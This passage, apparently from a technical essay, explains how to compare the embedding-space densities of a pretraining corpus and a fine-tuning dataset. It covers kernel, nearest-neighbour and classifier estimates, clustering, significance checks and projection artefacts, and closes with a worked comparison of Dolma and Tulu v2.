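A KDE runs in any number of dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions it behaves quite differently from the example on the line. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, sets out the reason. The squared distance between two random vectors is a sum of d contributions, one per coordinate. If these are independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

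$$\text{average distance}\approx\sqrt{d\mu},\qquad \text{standard deviation}\approx\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{\mu}},\qquad \text{relative spread}\approx\frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{d}}.$$

The average distance between two random points grows with the square root of the dimension. If their coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution, it is about 2.3 in 3 dimensions and 24.5 in 300, while the spread stays at about 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots 10,000 such distances, and in 300 dimensions none is below 20.

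The kernel then exponentiates these nearly equal distances. Suppose one point in 300 dimensions is unusually close, at distance 22, and the others are at 24.5. With bandwidth 1, the close point gets about 10²⁵ times the weight of any other, so the density estimate depends on that point alone. With bandwidth 10, it gets only 1.8 times the weight, and the estimate hardly distinguishes near from far. Some bandwidths between these extremes are usable, but the range is much narrower than in low dimensions.

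*Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) finds that a kernel density estimate (KDE) has a critical bandwidth below which a handful of the nearest points supply most of the sum, however large the dataset is. For Gaussian data with 164 points in 51 dimensions, the critical bandwidth is about 1.37. In the cases the paper analyses, the bandwidth with the lowest KL divergence is below the critical value, so a well-tuned KDE in high dimensions depends mostly on the distance to the nearest few data points. Text embeddings are more clustered than Gaussian data, so the exact thresholds don't carry over, but I think the general conclusion probably does.

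It is less clear how badly distances concentrate in real embeddings. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) showed that the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest under much broader conditions than independent coordinates, and their experiments found the effect in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. However, Lopez Fune's experiments use only synthetic data with independent coordinates, while text embeddings have correlated coordinates and so effectively vary in fewer dimensions than they have. Close matches evidently still stood out in the planted-paraphrase test described earlier, which is encouraging. But distances between largely unrelated texts do lose meaning, and these make up most of the terms in a KDE.

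Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by reducing the vectors to two dimensions before estimating density. This restores contrast, but texts that are far apart in the full space may end up at the same point.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

The distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in a corpus gives a density estimate without a kernel. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) gives the underlying relation: near x, the share of the data within a small distance ε is roughly C(x)ε^m. Here m is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary, and C(x) is proportional to the density. If the k-th neighbour lies at distance r_k, the share within that distance is k/n, so

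$$C(x)\approx\frac{k}{n\,r_k^{\,m}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\approx\frac{n_q}{n_p}\left(\frac{r_k^{(q)}}{r_k^{(p)}}\right)^{m},$$

with n_p and n_q for the two sample sizes and the superscripts marking the corpus in which we search.

The nearest-neighbour method requires a choice of k instead of a bandwidth, and the density ratio depends on that choice. At x = 0 in the example on the line, with k = 3, the third-nearest pretraining text is at distance 1 and the third-nearest fine-tuning text is at distance 5. The sample sizes are equal and m = 1, so the ratio is 5. With k = 4, the distances are 5 and 6, and the ratio falls to 1.2. With k = 2, the ratio is infinite because two pretraining texts are at 0.

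A k-nearest-neighbour estimate adapts the size of its neighbourhood to the data. The neighbourhood is small where texts are crowded, which lets the estimate pick up fine detail, and widens in sparse regions until it holds k texts, so the estimate doesn't shrink to almost nothing as the tail of a Gaussian does. The texts behind each estimate are also easy to list and read.

The estimated density ratio is very sensitive to the exponent m. If fine-tuning neighbours are 10% farther away than pretraining neighbours, the ratio is 2.6 for m = 10 but about 10¹⁶ for m = 384. Estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough, so the size of the ratio is uncertain. Ranking points by the ratio is much more reliable, because if m is about the same everywhere, points with a larger r_k^{(q)}/r_k^{(p)} have a larger density ratio, whatever m is. Sample size still matters when comparing raw distances, because neighbours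 get closer as a sample grows. Drawing equal numbers of texts from both corpora avoids this problem.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* describes "nuisance hubs", points in high-dimensional space that become the nearest neighbour of many others only because distances concentrate, and that may not be close to any of them. An estimate based on a single nearest neighbour is therefore unreliable. Averaging the distances to ten or more neighbours gives a more stable estimate, and reading a few of those neighbours will usually reveal a hub.

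### Density over billions of texts

An exact KDE compares each query with every text in the corpus. For 3.5 billion passages and 384-dimensional vectors, that is about 1.3 trillion multiplications per query. Averaging over a random sample takes less computation and is unbiased, but it can easily miss rare close matches. If 1,000 of the 3.5 billion passages closely resemble the query, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.3% chance of containing any of them. Karppa and colleagues explain that the sample size needed for a given relative error grows as the density falls. For an unnormalised KDE value of 0.00001 and a relative error of 10%, the required sample size is on the order of ten million.

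Their method, DEANN (Density Estimation from Approximate Nearest Neighbors), treats near and far points separately:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of the query with a fast, approximate search.
2. Compute the average kernel value over those k points exactly. Call it Z_near.
3. Draw m points at random from the rest of the corpus and compute their average kernel value, Z_far.
4. Combine the two in proportion to the number of points each represents:

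$$\widehat{\mathrm{KDE}}(x)=\frac{k}{n}\,Z_{\text{near}}+\frac{n-k}{n}\,Z_{\text{far}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased even when the search misses some true neighbours. A missed neighbour remains in the rest of the corpus, where the random sample can pick it up, so a poor search only makes the estimate noisier. In one test, the search returned just 23% of the true neighbours, but the average error was still below 10%.

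Karppa and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. On 108,000 image vectors, with the bandwidth set so that the median KDE value was 0.00001, the method took 0.18 milliseconds per query, compared with 1.06 for the exact sum and 4.5 for random sampling alone. At wider bandwidths, random sampling usually did as well or better. On a set of 1.2 million word vectors, the dataset closest to text embeddings, random sampling was the best choice at every bandwidth. KDE values are also sensitive to the bandwidth. On the image vectors, reducing it from 3.3 to 0.86 lowered the median KDE value a thousandfold.

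The largest of those datasets had 2.5 million points. Kirchenbauer and colleagues applied the method to 3.5 billion passages of the Pile, using 1,000 exact neighbours and 10,000 random passages per query. At this scale the neighbours' weight is

$$\frac{k}{n}=\frac{1{,}000}{3{,}500{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000003,$$

while the random passages get a weight of almost exactly 1. Suppose the embedding vectors have length 1, a query's neighbours all have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, and unrelated passages have a similarity of 0.1. The squared distance is 2 − 2 × similarity, so it is 0.4 for the neighbours and 1.8 for the rest. The two parts then compare as follows:

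| | Bandwidth 0.5 | Bandwidth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel value of a neighbour | 0.45 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Kernel value of an unrelated passage | 0.027 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Neighbours' part after weighting | 0.00000013 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Random part after weighting | 0.027 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At bandwidth 0.5, the random part is about 200,000 times as large as the neighbours' part. Even replacing the 1,000 close neighbours with perfect copies of the query would not visibly change the total. Sampling noise alone hides the neighbours' contribution. If the kernel values of the random passages have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 10,000 of them has a standard error of 0.0002, which is well over a thousand times that contribution. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed this effect in their data and reported the two parts separately.

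The exact sum over all 3.5 billion passages would give the same answer, so DEANN's approximation is not the cause. At that bandwidth, a vast number of slightly similar texts together contribute more than a thousand very similar ones. The column for bandwidth 0.1 shows the opposite case, where the neighbours contribute the whole estimate.

The two parts also measure different things. The neighbours' part measures whether the corpus contains anything much like the query, while the random part measures how close the query is to the corpus as a whole. In high dimensions, a bland text can score well on the random part because, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues put it, being closer on average to random points means being close to "nothing in particular". In their experiments, the two parts were related to the model's perplexity in opposite directions. A combined figure hides these differences, so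 a report should give both parts along with k, m, n and the bandwidth.

Comparing two corpora by their neighbours' parts requires multiplying each corpus's Z_near by k/n, where n is the number of points in the corpus. Z_near is an average over k points, so it does not account for n. Without the k/n factor, the larger corpus will tend to look denser because a larger collection contains closer matches.

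### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

If only the ratio matters, there is no need to estimate either density. One can train a classifier to tell the two corpora apart and convert its output into a ratio. Label each pretraining text 1 and each fine-tuning text 0, and let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x comes from pretraining. With n_p pretraining and n_q fine-tuning texts in the training set, Bayes' rule gives the ideal classifier as

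$$c(x)=\frac{n_p\,p(x)}{n_p\,p(x)+n_q\,q(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

The second factor is the odds that the text comes from pretraining. The first corrects for unequal sample sizes.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 90,000 pretraining and 10,000 fine-tuning texts, and it gives a text a 0.95 probability of coming from pretraining. The odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19, but multiplying by 10,000/90,000 to correct for the unequal class sizes gives a density ratio of only about 2.1. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a ratio of 1, because nine in ten training texts came from pretraining. At 0.80, the text probably came from pretraining, but the ratio is 0.44, so the fine-tuning data are more than twice as dense around it. If the classes are balanced during training, by sampling or weighting, the odds already estimate the density ratio and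 don't need this correction.

The classifier's main advantage over a KDE is that it learns which directions in the embedding space separate the corpora and gives the others little weight. This avoids much of the difficulty of using distances in hundreds of dimensions. A logistic regression on the embeddings is often enough for a first attempt and trains in minutes on a sample of 100,000 examples.

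However, the classifier's probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of held-out texts given a probability of 0.95 should come from pretraining. Calibration matters most for probabilities near 1. With the sample sizes above, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to ratios of 111 and 1,111, and few classifiers are accurate to the fourth decimal place. We should also hold out the texts whose ratios we want from the classifier's training data, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and give them extreme probabilities.

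The more serious difficulty is that web pages and instruction-response pairs may be too easy to tell apart. If nearly every response in the fine-tuning data opens by restating the question, a classifier can rely on that pattern and ignore the subject. Every pretraining text then gets a probability near 1 of being pretraining data, whether or not the fine-tuning data cover its topic. The resulting ratios correctly describe the corpora, but they measure format, so they are useless for finding missing topics. Rewriting a sample of pretraining passages as question-answer pairs before training the classifier would reduce this problem, but could add the rewriting model's own style.

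A classifier also estimates only the ratio of the two densities, so a text with a high ratio may be an outlier in both corpora. In a region with almost no data from either corpus, the classifier extrapolates the ratio from other regions. Measuring a text's distance to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining sample takes little compute and can screen out such outliers.

### Distances that give a single number

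Several measures reduce the comparison to one number, which can be enough for a developer who just wants to know which of twenty candidate fine-tuning sets is closest to the pretraining corpus.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each corpus to the average similarity between them. With k(·,·) for a kernel such as the Gaussian, x and x′ for pretraining texts and y and y′ for fine-tuning texts,

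$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example on the line, the average kernel values for bandwidth 1 are 0.527 within pretraining, 0.695 within fine-tuning and 0.202 between the two, which gives an MMD² of about 0.82. These averages include each text's pairing with itself. For bandwidth 3, MMD² is about 0.72, whereas the density ratio at 0 changed by a factor of roughly 2,500 between these bandwidths. MMD is much steadier because it contains no division, but for the same reason it is insensitive to regions with little text. A topic that makes up 0.1% of the pretraining text barely affects the averages, even if the fine-tuning set omits it.

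MAUVE, a score introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written with human-written text, clusters the embeddings of both corpora together. The fractions of each corpus that fall in each cluster form two histograms, P and Q. For each λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE forms the mixture R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes the KL divergence of P and of Q from it. It then rescales the divergences so that 0 becomes 1 and large values approach 0. The rescaled pairs trace a curve as λ varies, and the score is the area under that curve, which is 1 when the histograms match.

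The two ends of the MAUVE curve measure different things. When the mixture is nearly all fine-tuning data, a large divergence means pretraining text falls in clusters the fine-tuning set lacks. At the other end, it means the fine-tuning set contains text that is rare in pretraining. Only the first is a gap in the fine-tuning set's coverage, but the area under the curve combines both. The score also depends on the number of clusters, and it doesn't reflect gaps smaller than a cluster.

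Classifier accuracy is the easiest of these measures to explain. If the classifier can't beat 50% on held-out texts, with equal numbers from each corpus, it has found no difference. Unequal numbers change the baseline, so with the 90,000 and 10,000 texts above, a classifier that always answers "pretraining" scores 90%. Accuracy also saturates. A classifier may score 99% on each of two fine-tuning sets because their formats are recognisable, even if one set covers nearly every topic in the pretraining corpus and the other covers only arithmetic.

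Fine-tuning sets that differ in important ways can get the same score on any of these measures. For example, a pretraining corpus might be divided evenly among ten topics. Set A omits one topic and is divided evenly among the other nine. Set B covers all ten, with 12% for each of five topics and 8% for each of the other five. The best possible classifier scores 55% in both cases. Yet the density ratio never exceeds 1.25 in set B, while in set A it is infinite for the missing topic. Set A would score as more distant on both MMD and MAUVE, but neither score shows which topic is missing. If the ten topics are equally far apart in the embedding space, a set without cookery gets the same score as a set without computer security.

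## Finding dense regions and gaps, and checking that they are real

To find which topics a fine-tuning set lacks, we divide the embedding space into regions and compare the two corpora within each one. We can keep every point above a chosen density level, run a density-based clustering algorithm, or divide the whole space into clusters and compare each corpus's share of each cluster. Each method also finds some gaps that come only from chance or from the method's settings, so we need to test each gap before writing training examples to fill it.

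### Points above a density level

A level set contains every point where the density is at least some level λ. Raw density values in hundreds of dimensions mean little, so it is easier to decide what share of the corpus the set should hold and work out λ from that. For half of the pretraining corpus:

1. Estimate the pretraining density at each text in the sample, leaving that text out of its own estimate.
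2. Sort the texts by density.
3. Set λ to the median.

The texts with density above λ are the densest half of the corpus. The level set has the smallest volume of any region that holds half the corpus, so it is a natural definition of a dense region.

To find coverage gaps, we need a second level, λ_q, set so that 95% of fine-tuning texts have a fine-tuning density above it. A pretraining text lies in a gap if its pretraining density is above λ and its fine-tuning density is below λ_q. If the two corpora had the same distribution, no text could meet both conditions, apart from estimation error. If 1,200 texts in a sample of 10,000 pretraining texts meet both conditions, about 12% of the pretraining corpus lies in gaps. The condition on pretraining density excludes texts that are outliers in both corpora, which a rule based only on fine-tuning density would include.

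The level set alone doesn't show whether the 1,200 texts concern one topic or fifty, so they still have to be grouped.

### Density-based clustering

*Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) defines a cluster as a connected part of a level set, which is the region where density is at least some threshold λ. As λ rises, the level set shrinks and its parts can split. For instance, a region of programming text might split into Python and JavaScript. No single threshold suits a whole corpus, because one high enough to separate Python from JavaScript may be higher than the density anywhere in a thinly spread topic such as local history.

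The algorithm they describe, HDBSCAN*, considers all levels at once and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range:

1. For each text, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called its core distance.
2. Redefine the distance between two texts as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This moves isolated texts away from everything else, so a few strays cannot form a bridge between two clusters.
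3. Link texts in order of the new distance, closest first. The result is a tree of clusters that merge into larger ones.
4. Read the tree from the top down. Where a branch with fewer than m texts splits off, treat its texts as dropping out of the parent cluster.
5. Score each remaining cluster by adding up, over its texts, the range of λ for which each text stays in it, with λ measured as 1/distance. Keep the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score.

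Suppose 100 texts form a cluster at λ = 1, which splits at λ = 2 into two clusters of 50. The parent scores 100 × (2 − 1) = 100. If both smaller clusters last until λ = 5, each scores 50 × (5 − 2) = 150, so the algorithm keeps both. If they last only until λ = 2.5, each scores 50 × (2.5 − 2) = 25, so the algorithm keeps the parent.

HDBSCAN labels any text it can't place in a cluster as noise, and in high dimensions that can be most of the data. The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* gives an example with images of handwritten digits. After a reduction to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN put only 17% of the images into clusters, although it grouped those almost perfectly. UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, raised the figure to over 99%, with slightly more mistakes. The same page warns that UMAP can split one real cluster into several. In a search for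 gaps, a noise label shows only that the algorithm couldn't place a text, not that the region around the text is sparse.

The results also depend on k. Araujo Neto, Sander and colleagues (2017) note in *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies* that a small change in k usually alters little, but some clusters appear only at particular values. Their method computes over a hundred of these trees with about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so there is little reason to rely on one k.

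### Comparing cluster shares

K-means clustering divides the data into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each text to the nearest cluster centre. McInnes and Healy object that the analyst has to choose the number of clusters in advance, that even stray texts are assigned to a cluster, and that the method assumes clusters are roughly round. These faults are serious when searching for natural groups but matter less when comparing two corpora, because any fixed division of the space allows a fair comparison of the share of each corpus's texts in each cluster. K-means also needs no bandwidth. A corpus's average density in a cluster is its share divided by the cluster's volume, and the volume cancels when we divide one corpus's density by the other's.

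Suppose we find four clusters, then draw 1,000 fresh texts from each corpus and count how many fall in each cluster. (Fresh texts are better because the cluster boundaries partly follow the accidents of the sample used to find them.) The counts below are invented:

| Cluster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Log ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 300 (30.0%) | 100 (10.0%) | +1.10 | 0.89 to 1.31 |
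| Programming | 178 (17.8%) | 406 (40.6%) | −0.82 | −0.98 to −0.67 |
| Household advice | 510 (51.0%) | 490 (49.0%) | +0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Property law | 12 (1.2%) | 4 (0.4%) | +1.10 | −0.03 to 2.23 |

With a of the n_p pretraining texts and b of the n_q fine-tuning texts in a cluster, the log ratio and its approximate interval are

$$\ln\frac{a/n_p}{b/n_q}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_p}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n_q}}.$$

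News and property law are both three times as common in the pretraining sample, but only the gap in news is well established. The interval for property law includes 0, so the corpora may not differ in how much property law they contain. With 10,000 texts from each corpus and the same shares, the interval for property law would be 0.74 to 1.46, which excludes 0.

If a cluster contains no fine-tuning texts, the log ratio is infinite and the formula fails. But when none of n texts falls in a cluster, we can still say with 95% confidence that its true share is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 texts.

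In a comparison with 1,000 clusters, about 50 of these intervals would exclude 0 even if the corpora were identical. The intervals are also too narrow when the sample consists of passages, because one long manual can put twenty passages into the same cluster and the formula counts them as twenty independent texts. Resampling whole documents, with all their passages, gives more realistic intervals.

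The number of clusters limits which gaps can appear. If k-means had merged property law with household advice, the combined cluster would hold 522 pretraining and 494 fine-tuning texts, a ratio of 1.06, which would hide the possible gap.

### Naming a region

The algorithm numbers each cluster but doesn't name it, so someone has to read some of the texts to learn what it contains. A random sample is better for this than the usual shortcut of reading the texts nearest the centre, which are the most typical and hide the variety of the rest. If a cluster is 70% recipes and 30% reviews of kitchen equipment, the twenty most central texts could easily all be recipes, but twenty random ones would almost certainly include a review. A random sample of twenty still has a 12% chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 10% of the cluster, and a sample of thirty has a 4% chance. Sampling each corpus separately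 is useful because the fine-tuning texts in a cluster may be of a different kind from the pretraining texts around them.

For hundreds of clusters, a classifier with a fixed list of labels is more practical. Wettig and colleagues released WebOrganizer, a tool that contains their 24 topics and 24 formats and the classifiers that assign them. They drafted definitions, had the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 label web pages, reviewed its labels and revised the definitions. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models' choices between the two were uncertain. Finally, they trained 140-million-parameter classifiers on a million labels from a smaller Llama model, and then on 80,000 from the large one.

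A label is a fair name for a cluster only if most members have it. Sam and colleagues measure this for data sources with a purity score, which works equally well for topics:

$$P=\text{average over clusters of }\;\frac{\text{texts with the cluster's most common label}}{\text{all texts in the cluster}}.$$

The value for each cluster is more useful here than the average. If 85% of a cluster's texts have the label "Software Development", that name is reliable. If the most common label covers only 35%, the cluster is a mixture and probably needs splitting.

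WebOrganizer's categories are broad. Mathematics falls under "Science & Technology", so a fine-tuning set with plenty of chemistry and no mathematics might show no gap under that label. Wettig and colleagues suggest dividing the categories further with the same method. They designed the labels for web pages and used each page's URL to help assign them. Fine-tuning examples have no URL, and a conversation with an assistant isn't a kind of web page, so a few hundred of the fine-tuning labels need checking by hand.

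*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) applies a second taxonomy to every document in a 24-trillion-token web dataset. Its twelve categories cover complexity and quality as well as topic and format. Some dense regions of the web consist of spam or boilerplate, so the quality labels are particularly useful for identifying real gaps in the fine-tuning data that should not be filled.

### Comparing a corpus with itself

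A null comparison runs the whole procedure on two samples of the same corpus. The true density ratio is 1 everywhere, so any gap the procedure finds is an artefact. The simplest version splits the pretraining sample at random and treats one part as the fine-tuning data. That part should be the same size as the real fine-tuning sample, because smaller samples give noisier ratios.

The gap fails this test if the two parts of one corpus differ as much as the two corpora do. With 1,000 clusters and about ten texts from each part in every cluster, around five clusters will look at least four times as dense in the first part as in the second by chance. We can therefore repeat the split 200 times and record the largest log ratio across clusters each time. A gap between the two corpora is unlikely to be sampling noise if its log ratio exceeds 95% of those maxima.

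The split has to keep all passages from a document in the same part. If passages from one document land in both parts, the parts resemble each other more than two independent samples would, and the test underestimates the noise. For the same reason, when splitting a fine-tuning set, all examples with the same prompt have to go in the same part.

A random split detects only sampling noise. It can't reveal a fault in the embedding model or an effect of format, because both parts share the same embedding and mix of formats. Comparing two pretraining corpora, such as Dolma and the Pile, gives a second reference point. If they differ by a factor of three on some topic, a factor of three between Dolma and a fine-tuning set is not remarkable.

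### Changing the embedding model and the settings

Vectors from two embedding models can't be compared directly, so we compare lists of texts. For each model, we list the pretraining texts that lie in gaps, then count how many texts appear on both lists. If each list contains 10% of the sample, two unrelated lists would share about 10% of their entries. An overlap close to that level means the gaps come from the embedding models and reflect little about the corpora.

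Liang and colleagues also changed the embedding model, but they judged the result by the benchmark scores of models they trained afterwards. Two very different lists of texts could produce similar gains, so the scores are better evidence for the training method than for the location of any gap.

Two embedding models can disagree without either being wrong. One may separate programming languages that the other groups together. A fine-tuning set without Fortran would then have a gap under the first model only. Reading the texts the models disagree on usually settles such cases.

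Changing the bandwidth exposes another kind of false gap. If a gap disappears when the bandwidth doubles, it may have been only the space between neighbouring fine-tuning texts. If it appears only at the wider bandwidth, the estimate may mostly reflect a dense pretraining region nearby. The equivalent test is to vary the number of clusters and the random starting centres for k-means, or k and the minimum cluster size for HDBSCAN*.

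### Separating format from topic

A gap can pass all these tests and still have nothing to do with missing topics, because the embedding model may be separating the two corpora by format.

One can test for this by having a language model rewrite each passage in a random sample of the pretraining data as a question and answer on the same subject, then repeating the comparison with the rewritten texts in place of the originals. Any gaps that close were due to format, so only those that remain show a difference in topic.

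One way to measure the change is to pool equal numbers of pretraining and fine-tuning texts and look at each pretraining text's twenty nearest neighbours. If the corpora matched, about ten would be fine-tuning texts. Results might look like this:

| Subject of the passages | Fine-tuning neighbours, original text | Fine-tuning neighbours, rewritten text | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
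| Recipes | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Format |
| Gardening | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Both |
| Court rulings | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Topic |

The test needs controls because passages picked for their extreme ratios will tend to look less extreme when measured again, even if their format doesn't change. Paraphrasing the same passages as ordinary prose shows how much of the change comes from this effect and from rewording in general. If a model similar to the rewriting model wrote the fine-tuning responses, the shared style alone will make the rewritten passages more like those responses, so it is sensible to repeat the test with a rewriting model from another family.

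Liang and colleagues did something similar for another purpose. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to turn pretraining documents from the gaps into instruction-response pairs. The pairs covered a narrower area than the original documents, but in a plot they still lay mostly where the fine-tuning data were sparse. This suggests that format did not explain the whole gap. But the evidence is weak, because the surviving pairs were not a random sample (low-scoring questions were discarded before answers were generated) and the plot used t-SNE, which distorts density.

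We can also run the test without rewriting any text, by using format labels. We select the pretraining pages that WebOrganizer labels as question-and-answer forums and compare only those with the fine-tuning data. Topic and format vary mostly independently on the web, so these pages should cover most subjects. If court rulings are still missing from the fine-tuning set, the gap is probably one of topic. The match is only partial, because forum threads differ from an assistant's replies in tone and length.

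### What a projection to two dimensions hides

Many published maps of training data are two-dimensional and often produced by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps the few perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It ignores which corpus a text comes from, so it can discard the direction that separates the corpora.

Imagine embeddings with three coordinates. In both corpora, the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 2, with the same distributions. The third is close to +0.5 for every pretraining text and close to −0.5 for every fine-tuning text, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each corpus. Across the pooled data, the three variances are:

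| Coordinate | Variance | Share of total | Kept by PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 67.9% | Yes |
| Second | 4 | 30.2% | Yes |
| Third | 0.2525 | 1.9% | No |

The corpora lie twenty standard deviations apart on the third axis, and the density ratio at a typical pretraining text is about 10⁸⁷. PCA removes this difference while retaining 98% of the variance, so in the plot the corpora coincide exactly and the ratio is 1 everywhere.

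The general relation is easy to state. Write u for a position on the map, and p₂ and q₂ for the densities there. As long as the fine-tuning density q is nowhere exactly zero,

$$\frac{p_2(u)}{q_2(u)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\middle|\;x\text{ projects to }u\right].$$

The ratio on the map is therefore an average of the ratios at all the points that land on the same spot, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. If a PCA map shows a large gap, at least some of the texts there lie in a gap at least as large in the full space, unless the gap on the map comes from sampling noise. A spot that looks balanced can still hide a gap, because a surplus that lands on the same spot can cancel it out.

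Keeping more dimensions reduces the problem. Sam and colleagues kept 64 before clustering, and found that PCA worked better than projecting onto random directions. One can also check a two-dimensional map by training a classifier on the full vectors of texts from a spot that looks balanced. If the classifier can separate the two corpora, they differ in a way the map doesn't show.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP lose density

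t-SNE and UMAP place points on a map so that each stays near its original neighbours. They usually separate groups more clearly than PCA does, but they discard density at the first step. Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021), in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, explain why. t-SNE gives each neighbour x_j of a point x_i the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

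and chooses the scale σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. If a point's neighbours lie at distances 1 and 2 and σ_i is 1, the weights are 0.37 and 0.02. Stretch the data tenfold and the distances become 10 and 20, σ_i becomes 10, and the weights stay the same. The rest of the algorithm receives only the weights, so it cannot distinguish a tight group from one spread ten times as wide. UMAP uses a different formula with the same effect.

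The area a group covers on such a map depends mostly on how many points it has. When Narayan and colleagues mapped immune cells from lung-cancer patients, 2,861 neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) from tumours took up far less space than 9,217 from blood, although the two groups were about equally varied. On a map of text, 50,000 nearly identical licence notices could take up more space than 5,000 varied essays, which would make the notices look much less dense than they are.

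Their remedy, densMAP, adds a term to UMAP's objective. For each point it computes a local radius, a weighted average of the squared distances to its neighbours, both in the original space and on the map. It then rewards layouts in which the logarithms of the two radii correlate. The equivalent for t-SNE is den-SNE. The table gives the squared correlation (R²) between original and mapped radii, where 1 would mean that the map preserved relative density perfectly:

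| Data | t-SNE | den-SNE | UMAP | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune cells, lung cancer | 0.004 | 0.650 | 0.045 | 0.590 |
| Blood cells | 0.052 | 0.704 | 0.000 | 0.712 |

Adjusting the settings of t-SNE and UMAP did not help, and PCA also preserved density poorly on the lung-cancer data. densMAP is a large improvement, but its maps still leave out roughly a third of the variation in local radius. It can also introduce artifacts. When jlmelville tested it on 1,000 synthetic points in *Leopold*, it placed one point far from all the others.

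A shared map can preserve the ratio between two corpora's densities even when it distorts each density, because stretching affects both corpora equally at a given spot, but only to the extent that the map keeps neighbours together. Experience with cell data is discouraging. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* describes density contours that show a population of cells in only one of two conditions, until changing the number of neighbours makes the difference disappear. *Quantifying Cell-State Densities in Single-Cell Phenotypic Landscapes using Mellon* warns that a kernel density estimate on UMAP coordinates is unstable because the layout is unstable.

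It is safer to estimate the density ratio before the projection, using a few dozen dimensions or a classifier on the full vectors, and to use the map only for display. Colouring each text on the map by its ratio makes the two easy to compare. If part of the map has no fine-tuning texts but the pretraining texts there have ratios near 1, the layout probably created the gap.

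## A full comparison: the Dolma corpus and the Tulu v2 instructions

Liang and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to expand a fine-tuning set. After sampling the data, they looked for gaps in the set's coverage, had a language model turn pretraining text from those gaps into instruction-response pairs, added the pairs to the set and trained models on the result. They call the method AITP, after the title of their paper. Average benchmark scores rose for all three model families they tried, but their experiments don't establish whether filling the gaps was the reason.

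### What the two datasets contain

The main experiment uses the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with Dolma and Tulu v2. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, list the corpus by source, and their counts give these shares:

| Source | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Reddit | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Code | 4.8% | 13.4% |
| Scientific papers | 0.9% | 2.3% |
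| Books and encyclopedias | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, assembled Tulu v2 from about a dozen collections:

| Part | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, conversations that users had with a chatbot | 114,046 | 34.5% |
| Flan, standard language tasks rewritten as instructions | 100,000 | 30.3% |
| Three sets of instructions with answers from GPT models | 80,000 | 24.2% |
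| Code | 20,022 | 6.1% |
| Tasks on scientific papers | 7,544 | 2.3% |
| Other | 8,878 | 2.7% |

A final filter removed examples that mention other AI systems, which left 326,154.

Going by these labels, Tulu v2 has no obvious shortage of code or science. Code makes up about 6% of Tulu v2's examples and 5% of Dolma's documents, while papers make up 2.3% of Tulu v2 and 0.9% of Dolma. Code has a larger share of Dolma when measured by tokens, but ShareGPT presumably also contains plenty of code. A density map could still show gaps in both subjects, because Tulu v2 presents them in a different form from Dolma.

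### The two selection rules

Liang and colleagues estimated both densities with a KDE on a two-dimensional PCA map of the embeddings. Their low-density rule keeps Dolma documents where the fine-tuning density is below 0.7, and their ratio rule keeps those where the density ratio exceeds 1.0.

Reusing the 0.7 threshold requires knowing the scale of the map and the bandwidth. If fine-tuning texts fill a square of side 1 evenly, the density is 1 everywhere inside it and the rule keeps no document that lands there. Doubling every coordinate lowers the density to 0.25, so the rule keeps every document there, even though the texts are the same. The bandwidth h matters as much because a two-dimensional Gaussian KDE can't exceed 1/(2πh²). With a bandwidth of 0.5, that maximum is 0.64, so the rule would keep all of Dolma. With a bandwidth of 0.1, it is about 16, and the rule could be quite selective.

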